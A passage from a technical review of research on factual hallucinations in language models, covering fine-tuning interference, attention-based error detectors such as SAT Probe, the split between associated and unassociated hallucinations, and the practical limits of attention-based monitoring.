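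Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a rival explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. They then checked known facts that were not in the training set. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. To find out which parts of the model were responsible, they allowed only some of its parameters to change:

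| Parameters that could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| MLP layers only | 94% | 78% |
| All | 95% | 78% |
| All, with no new facts in the training | Not applicable | 96% |

Training only the MLPs caused nearly as much forgetting as training everything, while training only the attention layers caused almost none. This is evidence against attention imbalance as the main cause, because training the attention layers could have reduced attention to the names. The forgetting doesn't require changes to the attention parameters, but attention to the subject may still have fallen when only the MLPs were trained, because heads compute attention weights from vectors that the MLPs have altered.

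Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar subjects. They taught a model that invented places were in real countries. Some of the invented names combined real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented names looked real, but by no more than 4 points when they were identifiers.

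They also tested names in between, in which identifier fragments replaced one or two tokens. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for the new names were to its vectors for real cities, using the cosine. These are the results for 10,000 new places:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
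| Mixed name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic mixed name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links each subject's vector to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" more likely for any subject with a similar vector:

change for Milan = (change for a subject identical to Bergadena) × (overlap between the vectors for Bergadena and Milan)

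If enough such changes add up, the model places Milan in Greece because it now associates the name with the wrong country, not because it ignores the name.

The identifier results are hard to reconcile with the attention account. The identifiers were paired with the same relation and the same kind of answers as the realistic names, and were just as unfamiliar to the model. If training on unfamiliar subjects lowered attention to all subjects, the identifiers should also have caused errors about Milan. But this experiment tested only one relation, with completely new facts, while Ghosal and colleagues used existing facts whose answers the wording made likely. Attention imbalance may matter more in their setting.

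Interference might also explain some of what Dang and colleagues found. Their 3,000 people shared only 250 surnames, so the known and unknown people had similar names. Training on an unknown person named Hsiao could have disturbed what the model had stored about a known person with the same surname, and the lower attention could be a side effect.

Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the forgetting with a method called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then penalised the model for giving probabilities that differed from the copy's while it learned the new facts. This reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the parameters was much less effective. Self-distillation protected recall without targeting attention to the subject.

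The same methods helped in a more realistic test, in which Qwen2.5 1.5B learned to follow instructions from 15,000 varied examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak. The drop was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points when only the attention layers were trained. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed instructions slightly better with self-distillation and somewhat worse when only the attention layers were trained.

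### Restoring recall without retraining

Researchers can also change a model's internal vectors or attention weights while it answers. If the right fact is still stored, a well-chosen change might recover it. Lu and colleagues, who traced recall across languages in Llama 3.2 3B, did this with non-English questions. The model answered only 21% of these correctly. In 22% of the errors, the right answer appeared in English in the middle layers, but the model never gave it in the language of the question.

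To repair this step, they calculated the average vector at the last position for translation prompts, subtracted the average for factual questions, and added the difference at layer 21. This made the model better at translating its own internal answer. When the middle layers had the right English answer, the model gave the right final answer 68% of the time, up from 40%.

The remaining errors arose earlier, before the right answer had appeared in English. For these, the researchers used prompts with worked examples to derive a second vector, which strengthened the step in which the relation reaches the last position. Using both vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by almost 38 points in the language with the lowest score. The gains came from better use of the relation and better translation, not from a direct increase in attention to the subject.

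*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) also changed attention weights directly, using prompts that include a false version of a fact, which the model can copy instead of recalling the true answer. Multiplying two of the 33,264 attention weights in GPT-2, or three of 270,848 in Pythia 6.9B, made the model favor the true answer over the false one in half of the cases, a large increase for both models. The increase is partly due to tuning, since the researchers chose the multiplier that gave the most correct answers.

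The strengthened heads took most of their information from the position of the false answer, not from the subject. A likely explanation is that these heads suppress the answer they attend to, so more attention to the false answer makes the model less likely to copy it. A monitor that measured only attention to the subject would miss this improvement.

The evidence that recall needs information from the subject is stronger than the evidence that more attention to the subject improves recall. When Niwa and colleagues removed the information that certain attention heads took from the subject, most correct answers changed. Strengthening those heads might not correct an answer that is already wrong. In the one-layer example, more attention to the subject can correct the answer for a dancer with a salience of 6, but the model still answers "actor" for a dancer with a salience of 0 if the subject's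 share of attention is below 1.

More attention to the name can do harm. In Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments, the feature that increased this attention also led Gemma 2 to make up an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

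## How well does attention to the subject predict a wrong answer?

Attention to the subject predicts errors fairly well when the model has stored little information about the subject, but poorly when it has stored a lot. The main evidence for using it as a warning signal comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who in 2023 predicted factual errors in Llama 2 models from attention weights alone. Cheang and colleagues later found that this kind of detector misses many errors that come from strong associations with the subject.

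### Questions as constraints

Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat a question as a set of constraints on the answer. When there is only one constraint, it is the subject. For example, a question about the year Michael Jordan was born has one constraint, the player's name. A request for a book that Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author and the period, and an answer that violates either is wrong.

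The study used over 40,000 prompts in ten datasets. In seven datasets, the questions have one constraint and cover topics such as the founding years of football teams, the directors of films and people's native languages. In the other three, the questions have two constraints and ask for books, for Nobel Prize winners from a given city, or for words that start and end with given letters. The models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. An answer to a single-constraint question was marked correct only if it began with exactly the expected tokens, so some answers marked wrong may have been right but worded differently.

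Before building a detector, the researchers looked at the attention contributions from players' names in questions about birth years. The contributions were large when the model was confident and right, and small when it was unsure and wrong. Accuracy rose with the total contribution across all layers. They point out that more attention could conceivably have accompanied more hallucination instead.

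### A classifier on attention weights

Their detector, SAT Probe, estimates the probability that an answer satisfies a constraint:

P(satisfied) = σ(w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + … + b)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each A is one head's attention weight from the last position to the name, so there are 1,024 of them in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted the coefficients w and the constant b by logistic regression on some of the questions and tested the result on the rest, repeating this for ten random splits.

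Suppose there are two heads, with coefficients of 8 and −3, and b is −1. If their attention weights on the name are 0.30 and 0.10, the sum is 2.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 1.1, which σ converts to a probability of 75%. If the first weight is 0.10 instead, the sum is −0.5 and the probability is 38%. More attention from the second head would lower the estimate, because its coefficient is negative. SAT Probe therefore tests whether the pattern of attention to a name contains information about errors, rather than simply flagging answers with low total attention.

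For a question with two constraints, the method estimates the probability that the answer meets each one and multiplies the two estimates. If the estimates are 0.9 for the author and 0.6 for the period, the estimated probability that the whole answer is correct is 0.54.

### Results by dataset

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared attention with two other signals. One was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer. The other was the subject's popularity, which they measured by the number of wiki pages linked from the subject's Wikidata entry and had only for four datasets. These are the AUROC values for the 70-billion-parameter model:

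| Question | Correct answers | Attention | Confidence | Popularity | Attention and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 66% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Founding year of a football team | 38% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Director of a film | 86% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Performer of a song | 44% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Citizenship | 69% | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | 0.70 |
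| Location of headquarters | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | 0.77 |
| Native language | 46% | 0.98 | 0.82 | – | 0.97 |
| Book by author and period | 17% | 0.84 | 0.76 | – | 0.86 |
| Nobel Prize winner by city | 21% | 0.71 | 0.75 | – | 0.73 |
| Word by first and last letter | 36% | 0.77 | 0.66 | – | 0.80 |

An AUROC of 0.81 is useful but far from decisive. On questions about basketball players, 34% of the model's answers were wrong. The error rate was 73% among the fifth of answers that SAT Probe rated least reliable and 6% among the fifth it rated most reliable. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with error rates of 88% in the least confident fifth and 1% in the most confident fifth.

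Confidence also did better on the other three datasets for which popularity was available. Attention had its largest leads on citizenship and native language, where a model can guess from the form of a name. The 0.98 for native language needs particular caution. Accuracy on these questions was 46–48% in all three models, while for basketball players it rose from 18% in the smallest to 66% in the largest. Errors that don't become rarer in a much larger model probably have some cause other than missing knowledge. The experiments don't rule out that the model is usually right about names from some languages and wrong about names from others, in which case a classifier could do well by recognising the type of name from the attention pattern.

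Combining attention with confidence usually matched or beat the better of the two. For headquarters in the smallest model, attention had an AUROC of 0.75, confidence 0.77 and the combination 0.84. Combining them helps because the two signals fail on different answers. For example, some false answers came with high confidence but almost no attention to the name. But for citizenship in the largest model, the combination did worse than attention alone.

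When a question has several constraints, SAT Probe can also use attention to indicate which one the answer probably violates, whereas confidence gives a single number for the whole answer. When the smallest model had to find a word by its first and last letters, it got the first letter right 93% of the time and the last letter only 23% of the time. SAT Probe predicted failures on the first letter with an AUROC of 0.85, but failures on the last letter with an AUROC of only 0.62.

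A detector can also use attention weights while the model is still computing its answer. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, weights from the earlier layers predicted errors about as well as weights from all layers on most datasets. A system that stopped at that point could save about half the time it would spend on answers likely to be wrong. In the largest model, the later layers added useful information, so stopping early made the predictions slightly worse.

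Replacing the attention weights with the sizes of the contributions made little difference. On single-constraint questions, the two versions differed by at most 0.02, except for citizenship in the two smaller models, where contributions did better by 0.03 to 0.05. This is surprising because weights can be so misleading. It is probably partly because SAT Probe learns a separate coefficient for every head, so it can ignore heads whose attention to the name transfers no useful information.

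The researchers also trained one classifier on all seven single-constraint datasets together. In the smallest model, it worked almost as well as separate classifiers. In the largest model, AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 for songs and from 0.77 to 0.71 for football teams. Popularity alone reached 0.76 for football teams. The attention pattern that predicts errors therefore depends partly on what the question asks, which fits Niwa and colleagues' evidence that different relations use different heads.

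### Familiarity or truth

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried to use the attention weights on a basketball player's name to predict how well known the player is. They selected 4,022 players with at least 15 linked pages, fitted a linear model to half of them and tested it on the other half. The predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.65 with actual popularity in all three language models.

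SAT Probe may predict errors only by detecting how familiar the subject is. Models get Kobe Bryant's birth year right more often than that of the little-known Gur Shelef, so a classifier that detected only familiarity would predict errors fairly well. But it would have no information about whether a particular answer is true, and would miss a wrong answer about Bryant.

Attention predicted errors better than popularity did in the main tests, but it may simply be a more accurate measure of how much a model has learned about a player. Popularity, measured by the number of linked pages, is only a rough guide to this. In steering experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, a feature for unknown subjects reduced attention to their names, which supports this possibility. To find out whether attention also contains information about whether an answer is true, researchers need to compare correct and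 false answers about subjects that the model has learned equally well.

### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues came close to such a comparison by testing detectors separately on associated and unassociated hallucinations. They count an error as associated if blocking attention to the subject's name changes the model's output, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, more than it does for the average correct answer. One example is giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace.

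Birthplaces are only an illustration, though. The experiments used 12,293 questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues left out relations such as citizenship because a model can often guess the answer from the name, so their tests exclude one of the relations on which SAT Probe most clearly outperformed confidence.

Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral 7B gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. How often each occurred depended strongly on how well known the person was, which the researchers measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. For Llama 3, the shares were:

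| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of the errors about the least-known people but 29% of the errors about the best-known.

Cheang and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. For the detectors that use internal signals, they trained classifiers on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested them on 200 of each, repeating this with five random splits. These are the average AUROC values:

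| Signal | Unassociated: Llama 3 | Unassociated: Mistral | Associated: Llama 3 | Associated: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights on the subject | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

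Attention separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers very well, but it was only slightly better than guessing for associated ones. In Mistral, the 95% confidence interval for associated hallucinations ran from 0.50 to 0.67, so the true value could be no better than chance. Checking whether a model gave consistent answers across five samples per question also worked less well for associated hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones in both models.

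The internal measurements suggest why. In the middle layers, the name contributed about as much to the last position for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated hallucinations. In early layers, the vectors at the last position had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 across subjects, because the prompts used the same templates. By layer 25 of Llama 3, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. When the model uses little information from the name, its internal vectors remain similar across people, and a classifier can learn to recognise them.

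A good overall AUROC can hide this failure. If one detector scores all the answers, its overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each is. For Llama 3, 84% of errors are unassociated, with an AUROC of 0.92, and 16% are associated, with an AUROC of 0.58, so the overall figure would be 0.87. With the mix of errors found among the best-known people, it would be 0.82. These estimates are rough because Cheang and colleagues trained the two classifiers separately, and a detector that relies on familiarity would probably do worse when every subject is famous. But they show that SAT Probe could get its results of around 0.8 while missing most associated hallucinations.

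A threshold also separates unassociated hallucinations from correct answers better than it separates associated ones. With the strongest internal signal, the vector at Llama 3's last position, a threshold of 0.5 caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. At the same threshold, the detector trained on associated hallucinations caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced the false alarms to 23% but also reduced the share of errors caught to 43%.

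### Teaching the model to refuse

If a model's internal vectors distinguish an error from a correct answer, fine-tuning should be able to teach the model to refuse instead of making the error. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two versions of Llama 3. They trained one to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, and the other to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated hallucinations. They also trained both versions to keep giving 1,000 correct answers.

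The version trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new questions that had led to the same kind. The version trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's internal vectors. These are similar across unassociated hallucinations, so training the model to refuse some of those questions generalises to others. The vectors for associated hallucinations vary from subject to subject, so there is no common pattern to learn.

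The version that reached 82% also refused 29.5% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. It refused 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, so its refusals did not separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. Training made only a single pass through the data and changed only a small set of added parameters. More examples might raise the 33%, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

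### How much the sorting explains

Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the two kinds of error. They sorted errors by what happened when they blocked attention to the subject, then tested whether they could use attention to the subject to detect those errors. By definition, an associated hallucination depends on this attention more than the average correct answer does.

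Suppose, for example, that the change in output after blocking is unrelated to truth and ranges evenly from 0 to 0.6 for both correct and false answers. The average for correct answers is then 0.3, so the half of the errors below 0.3 count as unassociated and the other half as associated. A detector that treats a small change as suspicious would have an AUROC of 0.75 for the unassociated errors and 0.25 for the associated ones. Its AUROC for all errors together would be 0.5, so sorting them would make a useless signal look good at detecting one kind of error.

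The real data don't fit this example, because 84% of Llama 3's errors fell below the average for correct answers. If blocking affected both groups equally, only about half of the errors would fall below it, assuming the values are spread symmetrically. So errors do tend to come with low dependence on the subject, but the size of the gap between 0.92 and 0.58 depends partly on the cutoff the researchers chose.

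Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling method makes the attention results unsurprising. They point instead to two other interventions, corrupting the vectors at the subject's tokens and corrupting the vectors at the last position. Both changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and less for unassociated hallucinations. These results provide some independent support, although corrupting a name and blocking attention to it both remove much the same information.

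Popularity provides better evidence, since page views come from Wikipedia, not the model. In Llama 3, page views separated correct answers from unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87, but from associated hallucinations with an AUROC of only 0.48. The probability of the answer shows the same split, but it is less independent than popularity because blocking can change the output more when a model puts most of its probability on one answer. The sorting may therefore favour confident errors. Some errors concern well-known people, come with high confidence and depend heavily on the name, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar subjects or unsure answers will miss them.

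Some answers sorted as associated hallucinations could be guesses from the name rather than the result of a real association like the one between Obama and Chicago. Asked for the father of an unknown Mr Johnson, a model might invent another Johnson, which would depend on the name even though the model had stored nothing about the person. If many associated hallucinations were guesses of this kind, associated hallucinations should also be common for obscure people, but they made up only 1% of the answers in the least popular group. Most guesses from names therefore seem to count as unassociated. This agrees with Saynova and colleagues' finding that blocking the subject barely changed such guesses in GPT-2 XL.

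The results also do not show that a model's internal vectors contain no information about truth. The classifier on the last position reached 0.69 for associated hallucinations in Llama 3, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. In the original version of the work, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) concluded that internal states encode only patterns of recall and not truthfulness. The revised version by Cheang and colleagues, published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, makes the more defensible claim that these states "mainly" reflect recall. The counts of correct and false answers are the same in both versions.

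### Other ways of sorting errors

Several other studies examine the same problem but don't sort errors by how much they depend on attention to the subject. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) used invented people whose surnames predicted an attribute with a chosen probability. It trained some models on these people from scratch and fine-tuned others from SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, then asked them about people who were not in the training data. When the link between surname and attribute was strong, the models tended to give the answer that the surname suggested. Methods for detecting wrong answers, including classifiers on internal vectors, became less accurate as the link grew stronger.

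Because the researchers controlled the link themselves, the result is good evidence that strong associations make errors harder to detect. The problem also extends to people the model has never come across, since a false answer based only on a surname can be hard to detect if that surname was a reliable clue in training.

A model can also give a false answer with high certainty even though it encodes the correct one. *HACK* (2025) identifies such cases by checking that the model encodes the correct answer, gives a false one to a natural prompt, and does so with certainty above a set threshold. Because the knowledge is present, a detector of missing knowledge has nothing to detect in these cases.

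Other results suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) examines false answers that are hard to detect because a model repeats them with high consistency. On PopQA, the popularity of the subject predicted which errors belonged to this group with an AUC of only 0.41. The AUC should have been clearly above 0.5 if these errors mainly concerned well-known subjects. The study selects errors by their consistency and tracks models through successive denoising steps, so it doesn't directly contradict Cheang and colleagues' finding about two ordinary transformers. But it does mean that popularity isn't a reliable proxy for every kind of hard-to-detect error.

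*H-Neurons* (2025) is more optimistic about internal signals. It reports that a classifier on selected neurons, trained only on general trivia, detected errors about familiar knowledge, errors on biomedical questions, and answers about invented things. But the familiar-knowledge test doesn't separate associated from unassociated hallucinations, so a classifier could do well on it overall and still miss most of the associated ones.

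Changing the keywords in a question may be a better test for errors that come from competing associations. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) found this particularly effective at detecting cases in which Llama 3.1 8B seemed to have the right knowledge but followed a link to the wrong entity. No family of detectors was best on every benchmark, and for mathematical word problems, detectors based on internal vectors and on measures of uncertainty did better than changing keywords.

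### What the classifiers detect

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what information a classifier uses to detect wrong answers. They tested 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. For each model, they trained a classifier on internal vectors to tell correct answers from false ones. They then blocked attention from later tokens to the main words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

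In some cases the verdict changed, and in others it stayed almost the same in every layer tested. When the model was given only its own answer, without the question, the stable verdicts again changed little. A detector can therefore find signs of an error in the answer itself, without information from the subject. SAT Probe can't use these signs because its only input is the model's attention to the question's constraints before it answers.

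The model's answers were more accurate, and their subjects more popular, in cases where the classifier's verdict depended on the question. Luo and colleagues conclude that detectors use the link between question and answer when the model has learned the fact, and the answer alone when it hasn't. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that subject information matters more for well-known people. But sorting cases by whether the verdict changed may again explain part of the result. If blocking the question tends to make the classifier label answers false, most of the verdicts that change will have been "correct" before, and most of those answers really are correct.

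These classifiers may instead detect whether the model would endorse its own answer. A model's judgement of its answer usually agrees with the facts, so a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers could be detecting either the judgement or the correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about mathematics and film actors, then judged in a separate prompt whether its answer was right.

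Lu therefore looked at false answers that the model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected. A measure built from the difference between correct and false answers often rated these false answers as more likely to be correct than the correct ones. A version that didn't use the model's judgements did the same in all eight tests of transfer between mathematics and films. These cases were selected for strong judgements, so they don't show how often the model's judgements conflict with the truth. But they support the general point that a signal can predict correctness on average without representing it.

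Asking a model to judge its answer can make it easier to predict from the model's vectors whether the answer is correct. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the vectors of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The classifiers predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.74 at the end of the answer and 0.81 after the model had read a question about whether the answer was correct. The AUROC rose in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Cheang and colleagues took their internal signals from the prompt, before the model answered, so they may have missed information that the model computes only when it checks its answer. However, Jang and colleagues' datasets include mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and they didn't test associated hallucinations separately. Given Lu's results, it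 is also unclear how much of the gain reflects the model's judgement of its answer.

Kim and colleagues sorted errors by behaviour when they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. They used their own definition of confabulation, an error that no rewording of the question corrects. Detectors gave higher scores to answers in which the model openly expressed doubt than to confident errors. For confabulations, internal signals were more informative than output signals, but detection remained difficult. This is compatible with the AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated hallucinations. Those also tend to come from missing knowledge, but the two categories differ because a model can have a strong but false association that no rewording corrects.

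Detection may also become harder as models learn more. *DECK* (2026) compared measures of uncertainty in Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the HaluEval questions, every family of methods scored only about 0.53 to 0.57 for Gemini, roughly 0.07 to 0.13 below the best result for Llama. It suggests this is because a stronger model makes fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to detect. These methods don't use attention, but SAT Probe shows a similar decline on some questions. Between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, accuracy on songs rose from 22% to 44%, while the AUROC of attention fell from 0.88 to 0.79. For films, accuracy rose from 58% to 86% and the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.73.

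A possible reason, suggested by Cheang and colleagues' counts, is that a model makes fewer errors from missing knowledge as it learns about more people, so associated hallucinations could make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Testing this would require the same sorting in small and large models of one family and, for a commercial model such as Gemini, also access to its internals.

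## Could a monitor based on subject attention work in practice?

A monitor based on subject attention would have to handle harder material than the detectors described so far have handled. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested SAT Probe on short questions in which they already knew where the subject was. People who use chatbots ask about several things at once, attach documents and expect answers of several paragraphs.

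### What the monitor needs

Only someone who can read a model's attention weights can run such a monitor. For a commercial model, that usually means the developer, since customers receive only text and sometimes token probabilities. Reading the weights also takes time, because fast implementations of attention never store them all. Binkowski and colleagues say that an efficient detector would need a specialised kernel, a low-level program for the graphics processor. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads attention while the model writes, which required a slower implementation. In a test with Llama 2 13B, monitoring added 2.6 milliseconds per token, or about 6% of the generation time. The detector's own calculations took only 0.3 milliseconds of that.

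The monitor also has to find the subject. Suppose a model writes, "Astrid Lindgren grew up on a farm. She was born in 1907." The year is about Lindgren, but the nearest word that refers to her is "She", and attention may already have moved information about her to that position. The monitor could measure attention to the pronoun, the name or both. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) solved part of this problem for Gemma 3 12B by training one small classifier, or probe, to mark where each checkable item in an answer starts and ends, and another to judge whether the item is false. The first probe could find "1907", but a subject-attention monitor would still have to work out whom the year is about.

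The choice of heads and layers depends on the model and the task. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, trained classifiers on how concentrated each head's attention was, using a penalty that made them rely on few heads. No head was selected for all four datasets or for all three models. But removing the 50 most influential heads did not lower the AUROC on trivia questions. Many heads evidently carry overlapping information, so several selections can work, but heads selected for one topic may work poorly for another.

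Training the classifier requires answers labeled as right or wrong, and the labels contain errors. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. Their labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, which agreed with a human annotator on 84% of 50 items. In a separate check, it found 81% of the errors that the researchers had planted in Wikipedia passages, but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, to label some of their data. It sometimes flagged statements that the source clearly supported, such as the city where a restaurant was located.

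Finally, the monitor needs a threshold. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of errors that the detector flags, but usually lowers precision, the share of flags that are correct. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and on how often the model is wrong.

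### Long answers, documents and written-out reasoning

For a short prompt, a monitor can measure attention at one position, just before the answer, but a long answer has many possible positions. Only the final digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong, for example, so Obeso and colleagues score each item by its most suspicious token. A subject-attention monitor would also need to measure attention wherever the model generates part of a fact.

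False alarms are also a problem when most items are genuine. In long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, Obeso and colleagues' best probe detected 72% of the invented items at a threshold that flagged 10% of the genuine ones. Suppose an answer contains 40 names and dates, of which 4 are invented. The probe would flag about 3 of the invented items and 3 or 4 of the genuine ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

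If an answer is about several subjects, the monitor has to link each statement to the right one. When a model compares Lindgren with another author, it may attend strongly to both names but attribute a book to the wrong one. Obeso and colleagues note that many factual errors are of this kind. Both the author and the book are real, so there is no invented name to flag.

When a model answers from retrieved documents, low attention to the subject may not signal a problem. If a document gives Lindgren's birthplace, the model should take the answer from there and may have little need for the name in the question. Low attention to the document can also mislead, because earlier words in the answer may already have absorbed the evidence. For example, once a model has written the first half of a town's name, it may complete the name without attending to the document again. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta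 and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how strongly the documents affect each token directly and how their influence passes through earlier tokens. This reduces false alarms about tokens whose evidence the model has already taken in.

Written-out reasoning creates a similar problem. A model may recall a birthplace early in its reasoning and copy it into the final answer. Attention at the end would then point to the reasoning, so the monitor would have to check attention where the birthplace first appeared.

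Evidence on reasoning models is limited. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attention-based detector did worst on Qwen3-32B, and suggests that the model's multi-step reasoning is the cause. But the detector's average AUROC across the four test settings was 0.78 for Qwen and 0.79 for Mistral 7B, which does no such reasoning. The difference is too small to show that reasoning makes detection harder. The tests also covered only short answers in English.

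### Which errors would get past the monitor

The table shows how a hypothetical monitor would perform on 100 of Llama 3 8B's answers about the best-known people, split in the proportions that Cheang and colleagues found. The flag rates are assumptions.

| Type of answer | Number | Assumed flag rate | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 15% | 7.8 | 44.2 |
| Associated error | 14 | 25% | 3.5 | 10.5 |
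| Unassociated error | 34 | 85% | 28.9 | 5.1 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **40.2** | **59.8** |

About 60 answers pass the monitor, and 26% of them are wrong, compared with 48% of all answers before monitoring. Two thirds of the remaining errors are answers associated with the subject, like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace.

The assumed rates are close to those implied by the AUROCs for attention in Llama 3. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.58 would catch about 83% of unassociated errors and 23% of associated errors while flagging 15% of correct answers. But each AUROC comes from a separate detector trained on only one kind of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on a mixture, the AUROC for unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, so a single monitor might do worse than the rates in the table.

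A stricter monitor would help only a little. Under the same bell-curve assumption, one that flagged 30% of correct answers would catch about 93% of unassociated errors and 40% of associated ones. The share of errors among the answers that pass would fall from 26% to 23%, but the monitor would also flag eight more correct answers.

For the least-known people, however, only 5% of answers were correct and 94% were unassociated errors. With the flag rates in the table, 19 of 100 answers would pass the monitor, and 78% of those would be wrong. The monitor would catch most of the errors, but there would be so many that the ones it missed would still outnumber the correct answers. For such questions, the model should probably decline or search by default.

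### Detectors that use attention more widely

Several detectors avoid having to find the subject by measuring attention across the whole text. An early example is Lookback Lens, by Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*. They wanted to detect statements that a document in the prompt does not support, so they compared attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. For each head, they calculated

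lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

C is the average attention weight on prompt tokens, and N is the average weight on tokens the model has already written. A classifier combines the ratios from all heads.

The ratio also depends on the answer's length. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a prompt of 500 tokens and 40% to the answer. When the answer is 20 tokens long, the ratio is 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.02), or about 0.06. At 200 tokens, the same division of attention gives about 0.38. A classifier could therefore mistake a change in position for a change in how much the answer relies on the document, much as position confounded the comparison of real and invented objects in image descriptions.

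Other detectors measure how concentrated attention is. Van Dijk calculates, for each head,

divergence = ln(number of tokens) − entropy of the attention weights

Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal. With four tokens, the divergence is 0 if a head attends to them equally, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it attends to only one. Very high divergence was more common in wrong answers. Length could also matter, since the largest possible divergence grows with the number of tokens, but prompt length and answer length alone predicted errors poorly.

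Binkowski and colleagues use attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention. They score each token by the average attention it receives from later tokens and give a classifier the highest scores from each attention head. The strongest sink was nearly always in the prompt and was usually the start token. Lower-ranked sinks were more often in the answer, and including a few of them improved detection.

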